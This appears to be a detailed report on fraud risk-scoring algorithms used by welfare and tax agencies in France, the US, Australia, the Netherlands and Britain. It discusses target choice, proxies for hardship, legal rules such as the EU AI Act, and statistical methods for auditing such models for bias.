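The organisations challenging the French scoring system want the Conseil d'État to annul an implied refusal by CNAF's director. In its brief, La Quadrature du Net argues that the system discriminates on the basis of economic vulnerability. It also argues that targeting single-parent families, about 80 per cent of which are headed by women, amounts to direct discrimination by sex.

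In December 2025 the plaintiffs gave the court CNAF's internal study of who receives the highest scores. According to ENAR, the study recognises that the algorithm has discriminatory effects. The Caf accepts that some groups are overrepresented but considers that a legitimate aim, limited staff and careful statistics justify this. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether the aim justifies the effect, and the court could accept every figure in the study and still rule for either side.

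CNAF's ethics advisers have also discussed the new model, which finds the target more often than the old one did and detects larger overpayments on average, according to CNAF (2025). These improvements in prediction don't show whether the target is the right one. According to CNAF's minutes of a later meeting, a court could treat the checks as automated decisions if the score largely determines whom inspectors choose, even though a person is involved.

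CNAF published the new model on 15 January 2026. Five days later it sent the court a brief that still defended keeping the current version's source code secret and did not mention the publication. La Quadrature du Net (2026) complained about this in a filing in February. The written phase was due to close at the end of January. The court does not appear to have published a ruling by early December 2026.

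### American tax audits with a different target

The French agency has not shown whom a different target would select, but American researchers have done so for tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of returns as well as suspicious ones, so researchers can train models with different targets on the same sample and compare the results.

The IRS also runs the Earned Income Tax Credit, in effect a large benefit for low-paid workers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues compared audit rates by race, using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and gave a range for each result. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to face an audit. Among people who claimed the credit, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4,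 so Black taxpayers' greater use of the credit doesn't explain the whole gap.

Larger tax debts don't explain the gap either, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often at every level of unpaid tax. The researchers trace much of the gap to the choice of target. The main programme for auditing these claimants looks for tax credits that people should not have received, and largely ignores unpaid tax on hidden income.

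Suppose Dana claims a $3,000 credit for a nephew who lived with her for five months, when the rules require more than six. Paul, a builder, hides $50,000 of income, which saves him $10,000 in tax and gets him a $2,000 credit he isn't due. Dana ranks above Paul if the target is wrongly claimed credits ($3,000 against $2,000), but below him if the target is all the money owed ($3,000 against $12,000).

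Elzayn and colleagues found this pattern in the random audits. The people who owed most tended to have unreported business income, and were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children. In the researchers' simulations, Black claimants faced more audits than others when the audits targeted wrongly claimed credits, and fewer when they targeted all unpaid tax. Audits that targeted all unpaid tax also found more of it, but each cost more because business accounts take longer to check than a child's address.

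The choice of target is only one cause of the gap. The gap was larger than the difference in wrongly claimed credits would justify, perhaps because the available data on custody and parenthood predict errors less well for Black families. A rule about where a child lives is presumably also harder to meet, and to document, for families who move often.

### Predicting whether or how much

An agency can also change its target from whether any money is missing to how much. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested this with nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The yes-or-no models predicted whether someone had understated their tax by more than $200, and the others predicted the amount. Each model selected the 0.644 per cent of taxpayers with the highest predictions.

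| Model | Target | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that found no significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model, similar to the IRS's traditional method | Yes or no | $6.1 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | Yes or no | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| Random forest | Amount | $10.2 billion | 23.3% |

Only 3.5 per cent of the yes-or-no random forest's audits found nothing, but it found half as much money as the simple model. It selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and no one from the richest fifth. Many of those it selected had made small, easily predicted errors. The model that predicted amounts selected mainly people with high incomes and found more than three times as much unpaid tax.

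Changing the target also worked better than correcting the model for fairness. When Black and colleagues required the yes-or-no model to catch the same share of wrongdoers at every income level, the tax it found fell to $0.7 billion, and it still selected too few of the richest taxpayers.

The better target would put more honest people through audits. Of the 1.1 million or so taxpayers the models selected each year, about 262,000 (23.3 per cent) would be audited for nothing, compared with about 39,000 (3.5 per cent) under the yes-or-no target. An agency that cares most about sparing innocent people could reasonably prefer the yes-or-no target, even though it puts more of the audits on people with modest incomes.

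Budgets can also push audits towards the poor. The IRS audits many low-income taxpayers by post, which is cheap. Black and colleagues found that a programme that maximised the return on each dollar of audit costs would select almost only these taxpayers, even if it used predicted amounts of unpaid tax. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning and colleagues, 2025) seems to favour auditing the rich. It estimated that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the lower half. It also counted the extra tax that people pay in the years after an audit, which the other study left out. Maximising return on investment can therefore favour rich or poor targets, depending on what an agency counts as a return.

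Predicting amounts worked for tax, but in a benefit model it could shift suspicion further towards the poor. People with high incomes account for most of the largest tax errors, whereas the largest possible benefit overpayments are to the households that receive the most, often large families with little other income. In the French sample, 33 per cent of households receiving more than €1,400 a month had a long, large overpayment, compared with 10 per cent of those receiving less than €200. The Caf also expects that choosing the files with the largest benefits would mean more checks on people with no income.

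### The target that was easiest to predict

Some designers choose a target because their model can predict it well. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country. The system's stated purpose is to find children whose rights are at risk. It scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables, and local offices receive a list of those with the highest scores.

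No database directly records which children suffer severe harm, so the model predicts a substitute. From five candidates, its developers chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer severe harm without entering such a programme, for instance because it has no places, a judge refuses or nobody reports the case. The model therefore picks out children who resemble those the agency has already dealt with.

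The headline measure of accuracy was 0.94, which means that if we pick one child who was separated and one who was not, the model gives the separated child a higher score 94 per cent of the time. At the cut-off the system used for alerts, however, it missed about one in four of the separated children.

The alerts look even weaker given how few children were separated from their families, about 3 in 1,000. Flagging the top 5 per cent would mean flagging 50 children in 1,000 and catching 73 per cent of those 3, or about two. So roughly one alert in 23 would concern a child who was later separated, which is the model's own narrow definition of risk.

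The model's risk scores rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that it worked as a "poverty detector". Poverty can put children in danger, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. But the target can't separate danger from official attention. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report, delivered in 2020, so outsiders can't check these results.

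### Robodebt's imaginary income

Accounts of welfare algorithms often include the Robodebt scandal in Australia and the MiDAS scandal in Michigan. Both systems relied on rules written by people, not on learned anomaly detection, and the worst errors came from a faulty definition of a discrepancy.

Australians on unemployment benefit declared their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency compared the two. If a person didn't supply payslips to explain a difference, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

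Suppose a man works for half the year and earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights. He then loses his job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully declares no earnings. The agency divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight. He now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, or A$13,000 in all.

If his benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100, the agency will calculate that it overpaid him by A$450 a fortnight and demand A$5,850 back, even though he received the right amount.

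A woman who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, and declared it, would have the same annual income and no discrepancy. The calculation therefore flagged people with irregular work, whether or not they had hidden anything. People with several short jobs also had the most payslips to find, sometimes from years earlier. Some letters went to old addresses, so people who had moved could miss the chance to object.

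In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by averaging was unlawful. The court later found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

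The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled unemployment claims and, between October 2013 and August 2015, issued findings of fraud without a person reviewing them. Under a rule similar to Australia's, it could take the wages employers reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. A worker who earned $6,500 before losing her job partway through a quarter would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks she was unemployed.

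The system sent people a questionnaire about such discrepancies. If they didn't reply within about ten days, even because they had missed the letter, it could treat this as evidence of intent and record fraud automatically. The state could then demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount.

A state review of 22,427 automatic fraud findings concluded that 93 per cent were wrong, meaning that the claimants had not committed fraud, though some may still have been overpaid. A wider review later found error rates of 85 per cent among about 40,000 fully automatic findings and 44 per cent among about 22,600 findings with some staff involvement.

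Michigan repaid about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that people the system had wrongly accused could seek damages, and later that year the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

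## Checking the design before a model is trained

Robodebt's designers could have found its main fault by working out by hand what the formula did to one man who had a job for half the year. An agency can check a planned risk model in a similar way, starting from the list of features and the target. Checking early can reveal faults before the agency has spent much on the project. Amsterdam spent an estimated €535,000 on its welfare model before dropping it, according to the Pulitzer Center.

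### A written reason for every feature

Before choosing features for its 2026 model, the Caf checked its data for sensitive variables. It holds information on seven of the grounds on which French law forbids discrimination: family situation, sex, nationality, place of residence, economic vulnerability, age and disability. Staff kept a sensitive variable only if benefit rules could explain a link between it and overpayment. They then used statistics to shorten the list, leaving 17 variables for payments made before income declarations became automatic and 11 for later payments.

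The claimant's gender and address both failed the test, gender because no benefit depends on it. The presence of a child over 19 passed because a grown child's wages and several age limits affect how much a family is entitled to. Variables for disability benefits also passed, but dropped out at the statistical stage.

The Caf made some exceptions. It removed nationality at once, although special conditions for foreign nationals could explain some overpayments. It also removed behavioural data, such as logins, phone calls and document exchanges, but kept one variable that records whether claimants correct their pre-filled income downwards.

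The French test excludes few measures of hardship, because the rules of a means-tested benefit can explain a link between overpayment and almost any measure of low or unstable income. The test also doesn't settle whether a model may use data on house moves. The Caf rejected address as a variable, but another agency could apply the same test and keep the number of moves, because housing benefit depends on rent and a move usually changes the rent.

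The Caf's published reasons vary in quality. One variable picks out students who say they will keep their room over the summer. Some leave anyway and keep receiving housing benefit, so the Caf can name both the mistake and the payment it affects. Another variable covers maintenance payments in the quarterly income declarations. It multiplies the odds of an overpayment by 1.9 both for people who declare such payments and for people who declare that they receive none, compared with people who never declared either way. In its comment, the Caf repeats these results without explaining them. The variable probably just identifies people who have to file quarterly declarations.

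Agencies should write down the reason for each feature, and whether they expect it to raise or lower the score, before they see any results. Afterwards, it is too easy to find an explanation for whatever the results show. For example, the Caf attributes a slightly lower risk among people on a back-to-work plan to their regular contact with the office, but in Rotterdam frequent contact was associated with high scores.

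### Three ways to count a move

Ruth's agency could apply the French test to three possible features, which rank people very differently: the number of moves, the number of moves the claimant did not report, and the number of days between a move and its report.

| Invented claimant | Moves | Unreported moves | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who reported each move within 10 days | 4 | 0 | 10 days |
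| A man who reported his only move after six months | 1 | 0 | 180 days |
| A woman who fled to a refuge, then a hostel, and told no office | 2 | 2 | Still running |

No benefit rule depends on how many homes a person has had. To justify counting moves, the agency has to assume that a move changed the rent or the household and that the claimant failed to report it. Counting unreported moves is easier to justify, because claimants have a duty to report them and the agency may still be paying for the old home. The reporting delay is even more directly related to the amount overpaid. If the rent fell by £150 a month each time, the man's six months cost the agency £900, while Ruth's ten days cost about £50.

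The two better features, unreported moves and reporting delays, both have practical drawbacks. To find unreported moves, the agency needs a second record of where people live, such as a population register, and that record has its own errors. Toeslagen's short-lived comparison of declared and registered moves was a feature of this kind. Once the man has reported his move, the agency can work out the £900 from his two leases without a model. His delay helps with prediction only if people who report one change late tend to report others late too.

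Hardship still affects these features. The woman in the refuge has the worst record in the table, and she has a good reason for it. People who move often have more chances to report late, just as they have more chances to make a mistake, so the number of late reports or the longest delay would again partly measure how often someone moves. The average delay avoids that problem but would still penalise someone who missed a deadline because she was in hospital.

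If an agency applied the French ban on behavioural data broadly, the ban would rule out unreported moves and delays but not a simple count of moves. The Caf's exception for income corrections suggests a more useful distinction between behaviour that can change the amount a person is due, such as reporting late or correcting an income, and behaviour that cannot, such as logging in.

### Whether moves measure unreliability

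Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) applies construct validity, an idea from the social sciences, to machine learning. A construct is something that researchers can't observe directly, such as poverty or a teacher's skill, and have to infer from things they can. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to.

Suppose officials say they count moves because people who move often are unreliable at reporting changes. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into several parts, and this claim has problems under most of them. Content validity requires a measure to cover the whole concept and nothing else, but a count of moves includes evictions and misses a partner the claimant has hidden. Convergent validity requires the count to agree with other measures of the same concept, such as late income declarations. Discriminant validity requires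 it not to follow measures of a different concept, such as rent arrears, too closely.

The agency can check the last two with a survey of a few hundred claimants. If the number of moves correlates at 0.4 with rent arrears but only 0.1 with late income declarations, it is a better measure of hardship than of unreliability. It could still predict overpayments well, because hardship predicts them. Ordinary accuracy tests cover only predictive validity, which is one part of the concept.

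Jacobs and Wallach also consider the consequences of using a measure. Claimants who learn that each reported move raises their score have a reason to stop reporting them, which would make the count less accurate and overpayments more common.

These checks work only if officials commit to one concept that the model is meant to measure. If an agency sometimes says its model finds fraud and sometimes says it finds complexity, it can always choose a concept that the features fit. The target label needs the same checks. Rotterdam's label "yes fraud", for example, had poor content validity because it included unintended breaches.

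### Reading Rotterdam's list of inputs

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that Rotterdam could have found its model's biases before using it by reading the list of 315 inputs alongside the history of Dutch welfare. The list included a mother's age when she had her first child, the length of the claimant's current relationship and the number of days the city had excused the claimant from job-seeking on medical grounds. It did not include how much benefit the claimant had received or whether they met the conditions for it. The paper argues that almost none of the inputs had a direct causal link to fraud.

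The history is useful because it shows whom investigators have singled out before. In 1984, a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She took the office to court and won. An official who knew about that case might have hesitated to use the length of people's relationships as an input to a fraud model.

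Van Schie and colleagues' argument is persuasive about features that lack a reason, but it is weaker as evidence that a reader could have predicted whom the model would harm. They wrote after journalists had tested the model, and they picked out 14 inputs that fitted their concern with gender and race. They also list the relative importance of each input, from 100 for age down to 0.45 for the number of past unmarried partners, but those figures exist only because the city had trained a model. Neither an input's name nor its importance shows whether it raises or lowers a score. In Amsterdam, the bias changed direction between the first tests and the pilot.

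Rotterdam removed some inputs in 2021, including gender, spoken Dutch, and physical and psychological obstacles to work, but it kept the number of children and the mother's age at her first birth. A review that removes the most obviously sensitive inputs can easily leave others that carry similar information.

### Drawing the causes

A causal diagram uses arrows from causes to effects to show how features affect one another, which a list of features doesn't show. Ruth's agency could start its diagram with hardship, moves, late reporting and overpayment.

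Hardship leads to moves, for example when a tenant falls behind on rent and loses her home. Moves lead to late reporting, because each move is another change to report. Hardship also leads directly to late reporting, because people without a settled address miss letters. Late reporting leads to overpayment. The last arrow runs directly from hardship to overpayment, because irregular wages are hard to declare correctly.

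The agency can now trace every route between moves and overpayment. One runs forwards from moves through late reporting to overpayment, and officials have this one in mind when they defend the feature. The others, which statisticians call back-door paths, run backwards from moves to their cause, hardship, and then forwards to overpayment through missed letters or irregular wages. A model with data only on moves combines all these routes into one weight.

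The diagram also gives the agency a prediction to test later. If moves cause overpayments only through late reporting, adding the number of moves should not improve a model that already has accurate data on delays and hardship. If the model has data on delays but not on hardship, and moves still receive a positive weight, that weight probably comes from hardship, badly recorded dates or an arrow that the designers forgot to draw.

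Designers draw the diagram's arrows based on what they believe causes what, and they can be wrong. Hardship and moving home can each cause the other, and data collected at a single moment often can't show which came first. The diagram also doesn't show how large each effect is, so a trivial route looks the same as a large one. Its main use is to make officials state their assumptions in a form that a housing adviser or a claimant can dispute.

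### A trial with invented claimants

An agency can test its design on invented data, as statisticians often do, because it then knows the right answer. It invents claimants whose moves have no effect on errors once hardship is known, trains a model on them exactly as it would on real claimants, and checks whether the model still penalises moves.

Suppose it invents 12,000 claimants, of whom 30 per cent are in hardship. Over three years, the people in hardship move twice on average and the others 0.5 times, with the numbers again following a Poisson distribution. A claim has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong if the person is in hardship and a 4 per cent chance otherwise, however often the person has moved. The correct weight on moves is therefore zero. A linear model would on average give these weights:

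| Features in the planned model | Points added per move |
|---|---|
| Moves only | 1.3 |
| Moves, and a low-income marker that is right for 80% of people in each group | 1.0 |
| Moves, and an accurate record of hardship | 0 |

The model fails clearly when moves are its only feature. Although the income marker is right for four people in five, adding it removes only about a quarter of the false penalty. An agency that assumed its income data would account for hardship could learn from this trial, before scoring anyone, that the assumption was wrong.

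The agency should run the trial many times, each time with as many cases as it plans to train on. With 12,000 cases, chance typically shifts the weight by about 0.2 points in either direction. With 1,000 cases, the shift is about 0.6 points, so a single trial could make a bad design look harmless.

The agency also needs a second trial in which each move does add risk, say 1 point. Otherwise, a design that detected nothing would pass. If the planned model leaves moves out, the agency can still compare the scores of secure people who have and haven't moved often. A gap would suggest that another feature, such as seasonal work, is acting as a proxy for moves.

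A planted fault shows what the planned training would do if moves were innocent, but not whether they are innocent in real life. The result also depends on the invented numbers, so designers should try several sets, including some that claimants' advocates propose. Invented records are also tidier than real ones unless someone adds irregularities such as retyped addresses.

### Asking claimants

In autumn 2021, Amsterdam presented its plan for Smart Check to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other outsiders. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw that the members wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them. After their feedback, the city considered fewer variables and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age, but the final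 15 variables still included the number of addresses on file.

These changes did not persuade the Council. After six months it stopped taking part, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It also considered the system disproportionate, given how few applications were fraudulent. The city continued with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved.

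Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. He may have been right that no version would have satisfied the Council, but it objected to screening every applicant, and removing variables could not address that. The city had asked the Council's members for advice on how to build the model, but they disputed whether to build it at all and had no power to stop it. Even the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

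An agency could get more from such a review by showing claimants each feature and asking what innocent events would produce a high value. Someone who had lived in a refuge could quickly explain why a claimant might have had four addresses. But a committee of fifteen can't cover every situation, and people who are moving from sofa to sofa are unlikely to sit on one. Claimants may also suggest a different remedy. Advocates in Amsterdam complained about having to document every change that might affect a benefit, and simpler reporting could prevent some of the errors that a model would look for.

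### What European law requires before use

In February 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind the Dutch data-linking system SyRI. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* explains that the court accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim but found that the legislation breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The law allowed the use of 17 broad categories of data and did not specify which objective facts could justify a finding of increased risk. The court also saw a danger that SyRI would make links based on bias, for instance against people of lower socio-economic status.

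A data protection impact assessment is a study of a project's risks to the people whose data it uses. The government had not carried one out for each SyRI project, arguing that one assessment of the whole law was enough. The court disagreed, partly because that assessment predated the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR.

The judgment is a limited precedent. The judges could examine the legislation but not the risk models, which the government kept secret even from them. They found a risk of discrimination but did not establish that any had occurred, and they left open whether SyRI broke the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions. An agency that published its model's features and a reason for each would be in a much stronger position than the Dutch government was.

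The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. If checks regularly lead to cuts, an agency could less easily argue that its score only selects files for a check. Some of the Act's main duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, sets out the revised timetable.

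| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR) | Applies |
| Ban on social scoring (AI Act) | Applies, since February 2025 |
| High-risk duties, such as risk management and checks on training data (AI Act) | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act) | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use when the duties begin generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although the original Act gave those used by public authorities until August 2030 to comply. France's model, in service since January 2026, could therefore avoid the new duties for years.

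For the fundamental rights assessment, a public body will have to describe how it will use the system and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will supervise it and what happens if things go wrong. The Act doesn't require the assessment to give a reason for each feature in the model. An agency could list low-income households as an affected group without asking why its model counts how often they move home.

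The 2026 regulation also permits agencies to use special categories of sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to look for bias if other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. Debt and insecure housing are not special categories, so an agency that uses them to measure hardship need only follow the ordinary rules on personal data.

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring covers AI systems that score people over a period of time on their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* count address and income as personal characteristics, and extra inspections as unfavourable treatment. One of their examples of a banned practice is a welfare agency predicting fraud from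 a spouse's nationality or from whether someone has an internet connection. Under the guidelines, an agency may use lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit.

In another banned example, which closely resembles the Dutch childcare scandal, a tax authority scores families for fraud using criteria that include low income and dual nationality, then stops their benefits and demands repayment. Because the example combines these criteria with severe consequences, it does not show that using low income alone would be unlawful. The guidelines are also not legally binding, as a Commission official said in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites and police*.

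A count of moves would probably fall outside the ban, because agencies collect addresses to pay benefits and a move can change the amount due. But under the guidelines, if a supervisory authority checks the system, the agency should show that its data is relevant and that any worse treatment is justified. That would be hard if the agency had never written down why it counts moves.

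## Testing a trained model before it is used

Once an agency has trained a model, it can test the model's scores as well as its design. Some tests need only the model and a set of claimants' records. Others need a measure of hardship, the results of random checks or months of new investigations.

### Changing one fact at a time

A perturbation test changes one feature in a record, holds the rest fixed and compares the scores. Ruth scores 0.13 with four moves and would score 0.03 with none. To see how much moves affect who is investigated, her agency can set everyone's moves to zero and count how many of the 1,000 people on its list fall below the old cut-off score. It needs to keep the old cut-off because a new top 1,000 would contain 1,000 people however much moves affected the scores.

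Lighthouse Reports ran tests of this kind on all of Rotterdam's inputs. For gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. They counted a score as high-risk if it would have been in the top 10 per cent of the original data, matching the city's cut-off. They also compared real groups without changing any records.

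Comparing a group's actual results with the results of changing only one input shows how much of the group's risk comes from that input. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed everyone's record to show one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the excess came from other things that parents have in common, such as a past relationship. Women's real scores averaged 0.01 more than men's, but changing only the gender produced a gap of almost 0.02, so other inputs partly offset the penalty for being a woman.

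People with financial problems were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, and more than twice as likely to be in that group as people without such problems. These figures compare real people, so they don't measure how much the record of financial problems itself contributed to the difference.

The journalists also changed several inputs together. For one profile, the combination with the highest average score was a woman with children, a two-year relationship and 500 days of financial problems. Mothers in financial difficulty were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite characteristics. When the journalists changed every record to describe a migrant mother, more than 26 per cent crossed the cut-off, over five times as many as when every record described a single Dutch man. When they used an estimate of the lower cut-off that applied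 to the city's actual claimants, nearly 50 per cent of the migrant mother records crossed it. An agency that tested only one input at a time could conclude that each effect was small and miss the combined effect on people with several of these characteristics.

Some of the altered records describe unlikely people, such as a parent well over 60 with a young child. A model will still score them, but it has learned from few or no people like them. House moves are especially awkward to test. If a program sets Ruth's moves to zero but leaves her time at her current address at only 90 days, the two inputs contradict each other. The agency should change both together, and use only values that occur among real claimants with otherwise similar records.

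Rotterdam could have learned some of what journalists found by running a script in its own code. The script was designed to check whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. The city confirmed that it had not used the script.

### How well the features reveal hardship

Hardship may also affect the score through several other features, which changing the number of moves won't reveal. To check for this, an agency can build a second model. It surveys, say, 2,000 claimants about arrears, debt and housing, then trains the second model to predict hardship from the same features the risk model uses. It tests the predictions on people it left out of the training. If the predictions are accurate, it measures how strongly the risk scores correlate with them.

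In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 claimants are in hardship. If we pick one person in hardship and one who is not, the number of moves ranks the pair correctly 80 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So we can predict hardship fairly well from the number of moves alone.

The risk model in that example added 2.2 points per move and 5 points for a declared rent that didn't match the landlord's figure. Suppose a fifth of claimants have such a mismatch, whatever their hardship or number of moves. The number of moves has a variance of 1.5, so moves contribute 2.2² × 1.5 = 7.3 to the variance of the scores, and mismatches contribute 5² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4. Predicted hardship rises linearly with the number of moves, so it accounts for 7.3 / 11.3, or about 64 per cent, of the variance in scores. If the agency corrected the weight to 1 point per move,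 the share would fall to 1.5 / 5.5, or 27 per cent.

The 27 per cent remains because moves do cause some errors in this example, so no particular percentage proves that a model is faulty. The test is most useful for comparing two versions of a model that find about as many overpayments. A low result can also be misleading, because a small survey or the wrong questions may make the second model predict badly even when the features contain a lot of information about hardship.

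An agency may not need data on individuals to find out which features act as proxies. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues studied the formula that the Dutch agency DUO used to choose which student grants to check. The national statistics office gave them counts, rounded to the nearest ten, of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance from the parents' home. From these counts, the auditors could see which features acted as proxies for migration background without learning any individual student's background. A statistics office that holds data on debt could provide similar counts for hardship.

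### Error rates among people in hardship

A high score is less troubling if the claim is wrong. To compare error rates between claimants in hardship and others, an agency needs outcomes from a random sample and a record of who is in hardship. Rent arrears and recent homelessness are fairly direct measures of hardship, though arrears miss people who pay the rent by going without food. Area deprivation is the easiest measure to obtain because it requires only a postcode.

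Some agencies already have suitable samples. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) investigates random claims every year to estimate fraud and error. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026), this sampling covered 91 per cent of benefit spending in 2025-26. DWP could run a planned model on those claims as they stood before the investigation, and compare the model's flags with the investigators' findings.

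The difficulty is numbers. Suppose a model wrongly flags 14 per cent of people in hardship and 10 per cent of other claimants, and the agency has outcomes for 300 people in each group. It can expect about 42 wrong flags in one group and 30 in the other. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.14 × 0.86 / 300 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would typically run from about −1 to +9 points, so the agency could not rule out that the model treats the groups equally. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would detect the gap only about one time in three. To detect it four times in five, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, it needs

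(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.04² ≈ 1,030

people in each group.

A much larger comparison group helps only up to a point. If 5 per cent of claimants have recently been homeless, a random sample of 6,000 will contain about 300 of them and 5,700 others, and the agency would detect the same gap about half the time. Oversampling recently homeless claimants would help more.

An audit of a small sample can even identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage. When the true gap between two groups was 7 percentage points, more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500 pointed to the wrong group. In the same study, counts of right and wrong flags for each group remained reliable after adding random noise to protect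 privacy, provided the sample had more than about 5,000 people. An agency can therefore let outsiders check its error rates without giving them anyone's file.

Testing for bias requires a much larger sample if the agency uses area deprivation as a stand-in for hardship. Suppose 40 per cent of claimants in deprived areas are in hardship, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. The model would then wrongly flag 11.6 per cent of people in deprived areas and 10.8 per cent of people elsewhere. This gap is only 0.8 points, compared with 4 points between people in hardship and everyone else, and the agency would need about 24,000 people per group to detect it reliably. If the agency finds no difference between areas, it has learned very little about whether the model wrongly flags people in hardship more often.

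### Britain's published figures

Several fairness analyses have examined DWP's model for Universal Credit advances. The department carried out one in February 2024 and released it to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information rules. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and that the department had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

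In July 2025 DWP published a fuller assessment, covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how likely the model was to refer each group's requests to staff, and how likely staff were to refuse payment after a referral. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. Each comparison is a ratio between two groups, and a ratio of 1 means that the likelihood is the same for both.

| Group | Compared with | Ratio for being referred | Ratio for a referral being correct |
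|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the most worrying. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were correct just over half as often. They were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to be referred wrongly. The ratio for people over 65 was 49, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data, and DWP advises caution. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and said it would retrain it.

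DWP regards a result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. The figures for couples show that this test is too lenient. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 1,000 requests from single people, and 30 of those referrals are correct. It would refer 83 of every 1,000 requests from couples, and only about 6 of those referrals would be correct. The model would wrongly refer about 77 couples and 70 single people, yet DWP would call this consistent. The assessment gives ratios instead of rates, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

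The figures for nationality can support opposite conclusions. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, so a referral was equally strong evidence for both groups. But honest non-UK nationals were still more likely to be referred. The IMA (2026), a watchdog for citizens' rights, reports that DWP assured it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. If so, other features must produce the higher referral rate, which is a reason to test what those features reveal.

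In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch says that the model is "riddled with algorithmic bias" and that DWP's analyses of other pilot tools also show disparities. With around a million people scored in a year, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so the size of the ratios matters more than statistical significance. DWP calls a ratio notable if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25, and several are far outside that range.

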